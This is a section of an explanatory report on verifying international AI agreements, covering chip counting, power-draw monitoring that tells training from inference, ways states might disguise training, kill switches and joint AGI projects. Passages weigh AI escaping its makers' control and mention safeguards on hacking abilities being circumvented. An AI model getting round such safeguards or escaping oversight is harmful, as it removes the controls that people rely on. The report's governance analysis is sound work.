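It is harder for a government to prove that it has no secret data centres than to prove that it has a declared one, because showing inspectors one site doesn't rule out others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that it helps to count something finite, such as chips. If a country owns a million chips and inspectors can account for 990,000, any secret project has to run on the other 10,000.

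Chips are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy without leaving a trace or carry across a border in their heads. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. Besides ASML and TSMC, the main bottlenecks are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the fast memory that the chips need. Most proposed agreements therefore limit computing power, even though the danger comes from what the finished AI can do.

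### Counting the chips

A chip registry would record every sale and move of every AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work for new chips, because governments could watch the few factories involved and halt any production they couldn't track. Thieves or smugglers could still divert chips on the way. A secret factory is a less immediate risk, because nobody could now build and hide one advanced enough to make frontier chips.

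Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The owners of many of the rest could probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

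Governments could find more of the existing AI chips by demanding sales records. But even if they found 98.5% of them, as the AI Futures Project expects, a country with a million chips would still have 15,000 hidden, enough for a serious secret project. That hidden stock could not grow if a chip registry caught all new production.

Parts of this system are nearly ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as "relatively established" and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide as "novel". It suggests using such checks to enforce export controls first, which would test the checks before a wider agreement depended on them.

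### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mostly by spotting their cooling equipment. About 10,000 chips of the H100 class, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, use 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A building that small rarely needs rows of cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of those.

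Electricity records can also help find large data centres, but they are less useful for small ones. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most businesses, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same. By one estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough to check individually. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Unlike satellite surveillance, this method needs the local power company's help, and a secret site could generate its own electricity.

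A government trying to hide a data centre could put it inside a factory or disguise the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their estimates rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Breakout time

Finding a secret project helps only if other countries still have time to respond. Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after it started cheating or left an agreement. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran would have needed two or three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The agreement aimed to lengthen that time to about a year.

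A country that hid 10,000 H100-class chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the same chips could then achieve the same result in about 97 days. Inspectors who searched for hidden sites every six months would have at least one chance to find the 290-day project before it finished, but the 97-day project could start and finish between inspections.

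How long a hidden cluster would take to reach a limit on training depends as much on the limit as on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster would reach those limits in the following times.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
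| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

MIRI's draft treaty sets the lowest ceiling, which a cluster too small for satellites to identify could exceed within a month. But a violator who exceeded it would still be much further from superintelligence than one who exceeded a higher ceiling. A low ceiling therefore leads to more violations that verifiers can't see, but makes each one less dangerous.

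### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare them with the registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspections also reveal little about what the chips are doing, because a rack training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. An operator can also change the software as soon as the inspectors leave.

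Sensors on a chip's power supply can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). During training, the chip repeatedly updates the model's weights, which changes the current it draws. It doesn't update them during inference. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

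They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, the software detected at least 99% of attempts, even without prior examples of that disguise. It detected only 48–88% of attempts using the fourth until they added another test, which raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%. At those speeds, the 290-day project above would take about 400 to 940 days, so even an undetected disguise would give verifiers more time.

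Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used one H200, but his software learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds. However, an operator who secretly ran training while the verifier was recording the permitted work could make the monitor miss later training.

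The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so verifiers would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. Both experiments are good evidence of a useful signal, but nobody has yet shown that it works across a whole data centre.

### Recording the traffic and rerunning the work

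Another approach is to record what enters and leaves a data centre and check samples of it later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a network tap, a device on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The tap turns all the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the original data, but doesn't reveal what the data says.
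2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust.
4. The facility reruns the work to check that it gives the declared result and follows the rules.

If the operator has misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

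The tap would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building, provided guards also stopped anyone from leaving with a hard drive. It wouldn't prevent the computation itself. Reruns can also be unreliable, because the same AI model may give slightly different outputs each time, and a cheat could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far it is only a design.

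Verifiers can check training in a similar way. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier reruns a randomly chosen stretch between two copies. Baker and colleagues would also compare the declared work with the total computing done, which sensors could estimate. If 10,000 chips were busy all month but the declared work needed only 7,000, the operator would have to explain what the other 3,000 were doing.

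### Guarantees built into the hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the verifier's rules into the hardware. Their device, called a flexHEG, adds a second processor to monitor the AI chip and a secure enclosure to protect both from tampering. The second processor could count the operations in a training run across many chips and stop the run at an agreed limit. According to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, such hardware could also confirm that a model had passed a safety test without revealing anything else about it.

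Rivals would have to trust the device, which could contain a hidden way to spy on its owner or switch off the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks of this kind in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed.

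An international body would also test a random sample of finished devices, taking some apart to compare them with the design. If it tested one in every thousand, its chance of finding at least one compromised device would be 63% if the batch contained 1,000 of them, over 99% if it contained 5,000, and only 0.1% if it contained one. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but a poor one against someone trying to copy a powerful model out of the system, who may need only one compromised device.

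Harack and colleagues expect new on-chip features to take several years, because companies would have to design and make new chips, and enough of them would have to replace the old ones. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which lets outsiders check what program ran without seeing the data. Devices outside the chip, such as network taps, might take only months of focused work. They would also be easier to trust, because rivals could build them together in less advanced factories.

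### People and spies

Whistleblowers could reveal violations that machines might miss, including secret research that uses few chips. An agreement could protect and reward people who report violations, and let inspectors interview researchers privately. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

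No insider revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than 15 years, a discouraging precedent for MIRI's proposed ban on dangerous AI research. AI researchers in democracies would find it easier to speak out, so the ban might be easier to enforce in the United States than in China.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without a treaty. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying would be enough by itself, because a rival can improve its security at any time. A government that discovers cheating may also be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source. Spying is more useful for checking declarations, since a country that files a false one can't be sure what its rival knows.

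### What inspection gives away

Inspection involves a trade-off between transparency and security, because information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because Saddam Hussein feared that they would expose the organisations protecting his rule. His fear had some basis, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq.

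Nuclear inspectors can often check compliance without learning how to build a better bomb. They can weigh uranium, measure how enriched it is and test dust for traces of secret enrichment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods might carry over to AI. Counting and sealing equipment seem the easiest to copy. But weighing a chip or testing the dust around it can't show whether it trained a forbidden model. The most direct way to find out is to examine the code, the data and the model, which companies and armies most want to keep secret.

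Even the location of the chips can be sensitive. A complete list of a country's data centres would help inspectors, but it would also give an attacker targets for sabotage or missile strikes. If an AI agreement collapsed, the information disclosed under it could therefore make a first attack more effective.

Harack and colleagues think technology could ease much of this conflict. Their main proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. It would take in the operator's secret data and the verifier's secret tests, and release only the verdict. They also suggest putting monitored military chips in containers that the owner could move to undisclosed places. Both ideas depend on very strong computer security. The neutral data centre, for example, would hold secrets that intelligence agencies would want. Countries could reduce the problem now by keeping new AI data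 centres away from military bases.

### Is it good enough?

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't reliably verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many small sites. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about verifying work that uses thousands of chips for months, but warn that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. The two assessments aren't independent, because the same small group of researchers wrote much of this literature. Miles Brundage, for example, worked on both reports.

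Scher and colleagues are more confident, and believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two views can both be right, partly because a halt is easier to verify than a selective limit. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can have the chips switched off, and it is much easier to confirm that chips are off than that they are doing only permitted work. Any useful work those chips did would be lost.

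The sceptical case is strongest for activities that need little computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Inference is also hard to control, because a country with a stolen or secretly trained model could run copies of it on far fewer chips than training required. Harack and colleagues themselves think states could verify compliance with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of work. They also think monitoring everyone who might improve algorithms is probably infeasible.

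In 1988 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union by telling senators, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He thought the treaty's layers of checks were enough. Within a few years, a similar combination of chip registries, satellites, sensors and informants could probably make it slow and risky to cheat on limits for very large training runs. It would offer much less protection against a small team that discovered a far more efficient algorithm. Governments have a reason to start early, because the number of untracked chips grows every year without a registry.

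## International agencies and joint projects

Somebody would have to keep a chip registry and send out inspectors. An international agency could do both, since neither the United States nor China is likely to leave those jobs to the other. Some researchers would go further and have governments build AGI together, to reduce the racing that needs to be policed.

### Five jobs and their models

People who call for an international AI agency may have any of five jobs in mind for it, and most cite an existing organisation as a model.

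| Job | Usual model | What the model does | Where AI differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Sums up published climate research for governments, which approve the main summary line by line | A full assessment takes more than five years, and AI companies keep much of the evidence to themselves |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Writes safety rules that governments apply to their own airlines and airports | Engineers know what makes an aircraft safe, but not what would make a superintelligence safe |
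| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons | Inspectors can weigh uranium but not software |
| Control supplies | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exporting countries agree what nuclear material and equipment to sell, and to whom | Chips give off no radiation, and a thief with a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it |
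| Develop jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Member states share the cost of particle accelerators | Particle physics has little military or commercial value |

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the 1992 climate convention, but global emissions kept rising. Agreement on the science can start a negotiation without settling who should give something up. Experts don't yet agree even on the science of AI risk.

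The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground aircraft, so its rules have force mostly because countries can restrict foreign airlines. Since 1992, the United States has restricted airlines whose home governments fall short of ICAO standards. Governments could likewise refuse to buy AI products from countries without agreed safety rules. That would work for products that cross borders, but a laboratory could lose control of a system before selling anything.

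France and West Germany were both founding members of CERN in 1954, which shows that recent enemies can run a laboratory together. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A joint AGI project would have to keep its most important results secret, so the common name for such projects, "CERN for AI", is misleading.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that many scholars advise against copying any single organisation. Some instead expect a "regime complex", a set of institutions with overlapping jobs and no clear hierarchy.

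### The plans of 1946

The most ambitious attempt to put a dangerous technology under international ownership came just after the Second World War, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. The State Department then asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson to draft a policy. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

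The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 assumed that inspections alone wouldn't be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use. States would keep their power stations and harmless research. The authority would also study weapons because it might otherwise fail to recognise new threats, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that, if the system collapsed, no state would gain too much by seizing those on its soil. The AI Futures Project's idea of putting data centres within a rival's reach has a similar purpose.

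President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch made its terms tougher, and five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the proposals.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
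| American bombs | The United States hands them over in stages once the authority exists | It gives them up in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Security Council veto | No mention | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |
| Control | The authority owns all mines and dangerous plants, and inspects the rest | The authority runs dangerous plants, but private companies do the mining and refining | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
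| Punishment | No mention | Swift and certain, perhaps including atomic attack | Each state punishes violations under its own laws |

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed first about the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its progress while the United States still had its bombs. The United States could then withdraw, having learned a great deal and given up little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards and that his government was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States was sending its soldiers home at the time and relied on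 the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

Much of the argument was about the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out that most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. The Soviet Union therefore saw the veto as its protection against being outvoted. Baruch thought a violator shouldn't be able to veto its own punishment. Critics such as Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the question hardly mattered. If a great power started building bombs, the other states could go to war with or without a vote, and a vote wouldn't make that war any less terrible.

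Inspection was harder to solve because a system thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed much of the Soviet Union to foreigners, which Stalin was determined to avoid. Yet in November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway doubts that this meant Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal helped him deny the Americans any political benefit from their atomic monopoly.

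That monopoly also made the United States less interested in an agreement, since many officials thought the country could stay ahead even after the monopoly ended. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the commission lasted until 1952 and that the IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted.

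Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Clearer drafting or a better negotiator would probably not have saved the plan. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, influential Americans seriously considered giving up the most powerful weapon in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the bomb's spectacular effect and to a widespread sense, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed.

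### What the nuclear comparison can support

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies likely to fail, and makes radical proposals respectable by showing that serious people once made similar ones. Her selection of works favours this modest defence. She included only those that drew on nuclear history for insight and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, so most of the writers she reviewed had already decided that the exercise was worthwhile.

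The comparison with nuclear weapons is most misleading when it leads people to expect that rivals will eventually have enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating. Hatz cites a similar argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If no such point exists, the United States and China may never reach the stalemate that made nuclear agreements attractive.

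Governments also built the first nuclear bombs, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and earn money from them. Hiroshima had shown how dangerous nuclear weapons were, and scholars in Hatz's review doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could get comparable support while countries still disagree about whether the danger from AI is real.

### One developer for the whole world

A month before the first AI summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed an AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority. Miotti and Wasil both worked at Control AI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only project in the world allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, the same ceiling MIRI later chose for its draft treaty. Companies above a second, lower threshold would have to show regulators that their plans were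 safe. Smaller projects could continue as before.

MAGIC would hire researchers from all member countries, work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and build more powerful systems only when its researchers and world leaders had good evidence that they could do so safely. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model anywhere. Governments would rehearse the procedures, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Countries that joined would get access to the consortium's expertise, and countries that refused would face sanctions and a ban on chip imports.

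Miotti and Wasil hoped most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but none did. Their plan also doesn't explain how the leading country would hand over its advantage without leaving itself or others exposed, which is the problem that defeated Baruch's plan.

The main attraction of a single developer is that it has nobody to race against. The common objection that it would be a single point of failure, with no other laboratory to make up for its mistakes, is weak for loss of control. Other laboratories couldn't make up for such a catastrophe, and each is another chance to cause one. If five laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of building a system that escapes and causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%, so a single project would be safer unless its own risk was higher than that.

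The objection is much stronger when it concerns the people in charge. Five companies can expose one another's abuses, compete for staff and appeal to different governments, while a monopoly has only the checks its founders build into it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the managers who handle the risks estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It also calls for plans to respond to stolen model weights and a power grab from inside. An internal team can warn of danger, but it would need outside help to stop the project's leaders.

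### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, describes a narrower project in more detail. MacAskill models it on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide communications satellite system. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the United States most of the votes, and its members later negotiated a permanent one.

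The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would get votes.

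Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block them.

MacAskill expects the allies to worry that the United States might take over once the project succeeded. Half the data centres would therefore be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect stored weights better than a model in use, because the project would presumably have to decrypt the model somewhere to run it, and a government that seized that site might not need the other founders'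 agreement.

The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project stop and start as it chose. Doubts about whether a leading country would use its lead for safety apply similarly to a project in which that country has 52% of the votes.

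He compares his proposal with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Why MacAskill might prefer the joint project | What it would do worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US government project | No single country controls superintelligence, and more countries share the benefits | It is slower and has more places for secrets to leak |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing and better security | It concentrates power and may reduce innovation |
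| A project under the United Nations | It is easier to set up and gives less away to authoritarian governments | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a war |

The last difference may matter most. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes the US would refuse to include it. He encourages China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries that don't join but stop their own frontier training would get cheap access to AI, shares in the project and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty.

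China would see this as much like the Baruch Plan, since it would have to give up its best models at the start and then depend on promises from a body with an American majority. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw this warning from the 1946 plan, that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The shares and cheap access improve on Baruch's offer, but they don't solve the commitment problem, because the project could withdraw both once it had superintelligence.

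MacAskill calls his view tentative. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues for a less ambitious arrangement, in which a company that investors around the world can partly own develops AGI under its government's rules. This needs no new treaty, so it would be quicker to set up if AGI came soon. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on the profits, but they couldn't do much if the host government took over the company.

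### When a project becomes a government

In a companion note, *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the board of the first AGI project might end up governing the world, even if nobody planned or voted for it. The board would decide what goals to give its AI. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, whoever controlled the AI would decide what happened everywhere else.

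They conclude that a project should belong to several democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They also conclude that its constitution should be temporary, because people will understand the problem better later and may have AI to help them. MacAskill's draft treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. They would also fix each country's votes in advance, so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

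MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a vote of all humanity, partly because they think global democracy is infeasible. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. And they argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens adds much more moral diversity than going from a hundred million to eight billion.

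That last argument is based only on how many people the coalition represents, but those left out would include nearly everyone with reason to fear it. Their governments might steal the model or attack the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this danger, so they want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible reassurance. A temporary constitution depends on the coalition's willingness to replace it, and when the time comes no outsider may be strong enough to insist.

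How dangerous a joint project would be depends on whether AI can give it lasting dominance. If rivals keep up or their nuclear weapons still deter, the project would resemble a powerful company owned by governments. If it did gain lasting dominance, its voting rules would matter more than those of any parliament.

### What exists now

The institutions governments have set up are far weaker than any of these. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm. That summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and to hold back models whose severe risks they couldn't reduce enough.

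Later summits turned towards investment and access. China and dozens of other countries signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation. The summits gained signatures as they moved away from the danger that prompted the first one, but none could bind the countries that took part.

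The other bodies differ widely in who belongs to them and what they can do.

| Body | Members | Powers | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten at its launch, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China | Shares testing methods, with no authority over companies | First met in November 2024 and has tested models jointly |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Reports yearly on the evidence, but not on military AI | The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed |
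| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Discussion only, also excluding military AI | The UN planned sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China invited all countries to take part | China's proposal stressed coordination and help for poorer countries, not inspection | China proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai |
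| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Can impose sanctions and authorise force | Heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in September 2026 |

The Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms told the Security Council AI could be a risk to everyone. A briefing creates no obligations, but the Council is the only body in the table that could impose them. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement, the same problem Baruch faced eighty years ago.

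The safety institutes have the most technical experience, but their network leaves out China. The United States, in turn, has little reason to join the organisation that China designed. The UN panel includes experts from both countries but cannot require companies to show it anything. The United States voted against the panel, which fits the White House's wider hostility to "global governance".

Countries might start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals and procedures and leaves firm limits to later agreements. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes one to share AI's benefits, address its risks and make legitimate decisions about it. Climate policy took this route, and progress was slow. Countries signed the framework convention in 1992 but didn't agree to the first binding emissions cuts until 1997, and the United States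 never ratified the 1997 agreement.

### Power and information

This record would not surprise realists in international relations. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have almost no effect of their own. In his view, strong states set them up to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. The vetoes on the Security Council and the 52% in MacAskill's proposal both fit this view.

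Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in 1995 that states wouldn't spend so much effort on institutions that made no difference. They agreed that powerful states shape the rules, but argued that governments often fail to cooperate because they can't tell what others are doing, and that an institution can provide that information and make their promises more credible.

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats without being caught and loses 15 if others catch and punish it. With a 20% chance of being caught, the state gains 5 on average by cheating. If an inspection agency raises that chance to 60%, the state loses 5 on average by cheating, so a self-interested state should comply. The agency can change the state's behaviour without any enforcement power of its own, but other governments have to impose the penalty. If they won't, better inspection won't deter cheating.

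North Korea's nuclear programme is evidence for both sides. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's plutonium didn't match its declaration, and the agency reported it to the Security Council the following year. The finding led to a crisis and then, in 1994, to a deal with the United States that froze plutonium production for about eight years. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had caught the violation early, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the programme by force.

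An international AI agency would be most useful in a stag hunt, where the United States and China would each hold back if sure the other would too. It would help least if one of them expected to gain a decisive advantage before anyone could punish it.

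## What other states can do

Most countries have no part in the talks between the United States and China, yet a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would endanger them just as much. The middle powers are those with enough leverage to affect what happens. Leverage matters more here than size. The Netherlands has only 18 million people, but no other country makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) similarly defines middle powers by their position, as states that can influence how people use AI but have to govern models made abroad by companies they can't license or tax.

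### Exposed without control

Middle powers could also end up dominated by whoever wins the race to superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper from the London AI safety company Conjecture, concludes that they have little chance of winning such a race and can't stop one alone.

In June 2026 other states learned how little control they have even over AI they already use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The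 department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington had barely considered its allies, who lost access as a side effect of domestic policy.

### Choke points

A government can refuse to license the export of something AI developers can't easily get elsewhere.

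| Country | What it supplies | What limits its leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML makes their light sources in California |
| Taiwan | TSMC's advanced chips | TSMC now makes some of them in Arizona, and Taiwan needs American arms |
| South Korea | Fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Micron, the third supplier, is American |

Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. No government appears to have used a choke point of this kind to slow AI in the United States. If the Dutch tried, Washington could withhold the light sources these machines need, and ASML could not supply them to any customer.

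A cut-off would also leave existing chips running. Suppose a laboratory normally quadruples its computing power each year, while better algorithms make each chip three times as useful. Its effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. Without new chips it would still triple, which is about 44% of the usual speed on the logarithmic scale researchers use to measure AI progress. The real slowdown might be greater because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, though a laboratory could free some by serving fewer customers. Withholding lithography machines would take longer to have an effect because existing factories would keep making chips.

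Using a choke point also encourages customers to find a way around it. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip-makers needed. The factories kept running, and South Korea found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals itself. Retaliation can work faster than finding a way around. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

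### Access to markets

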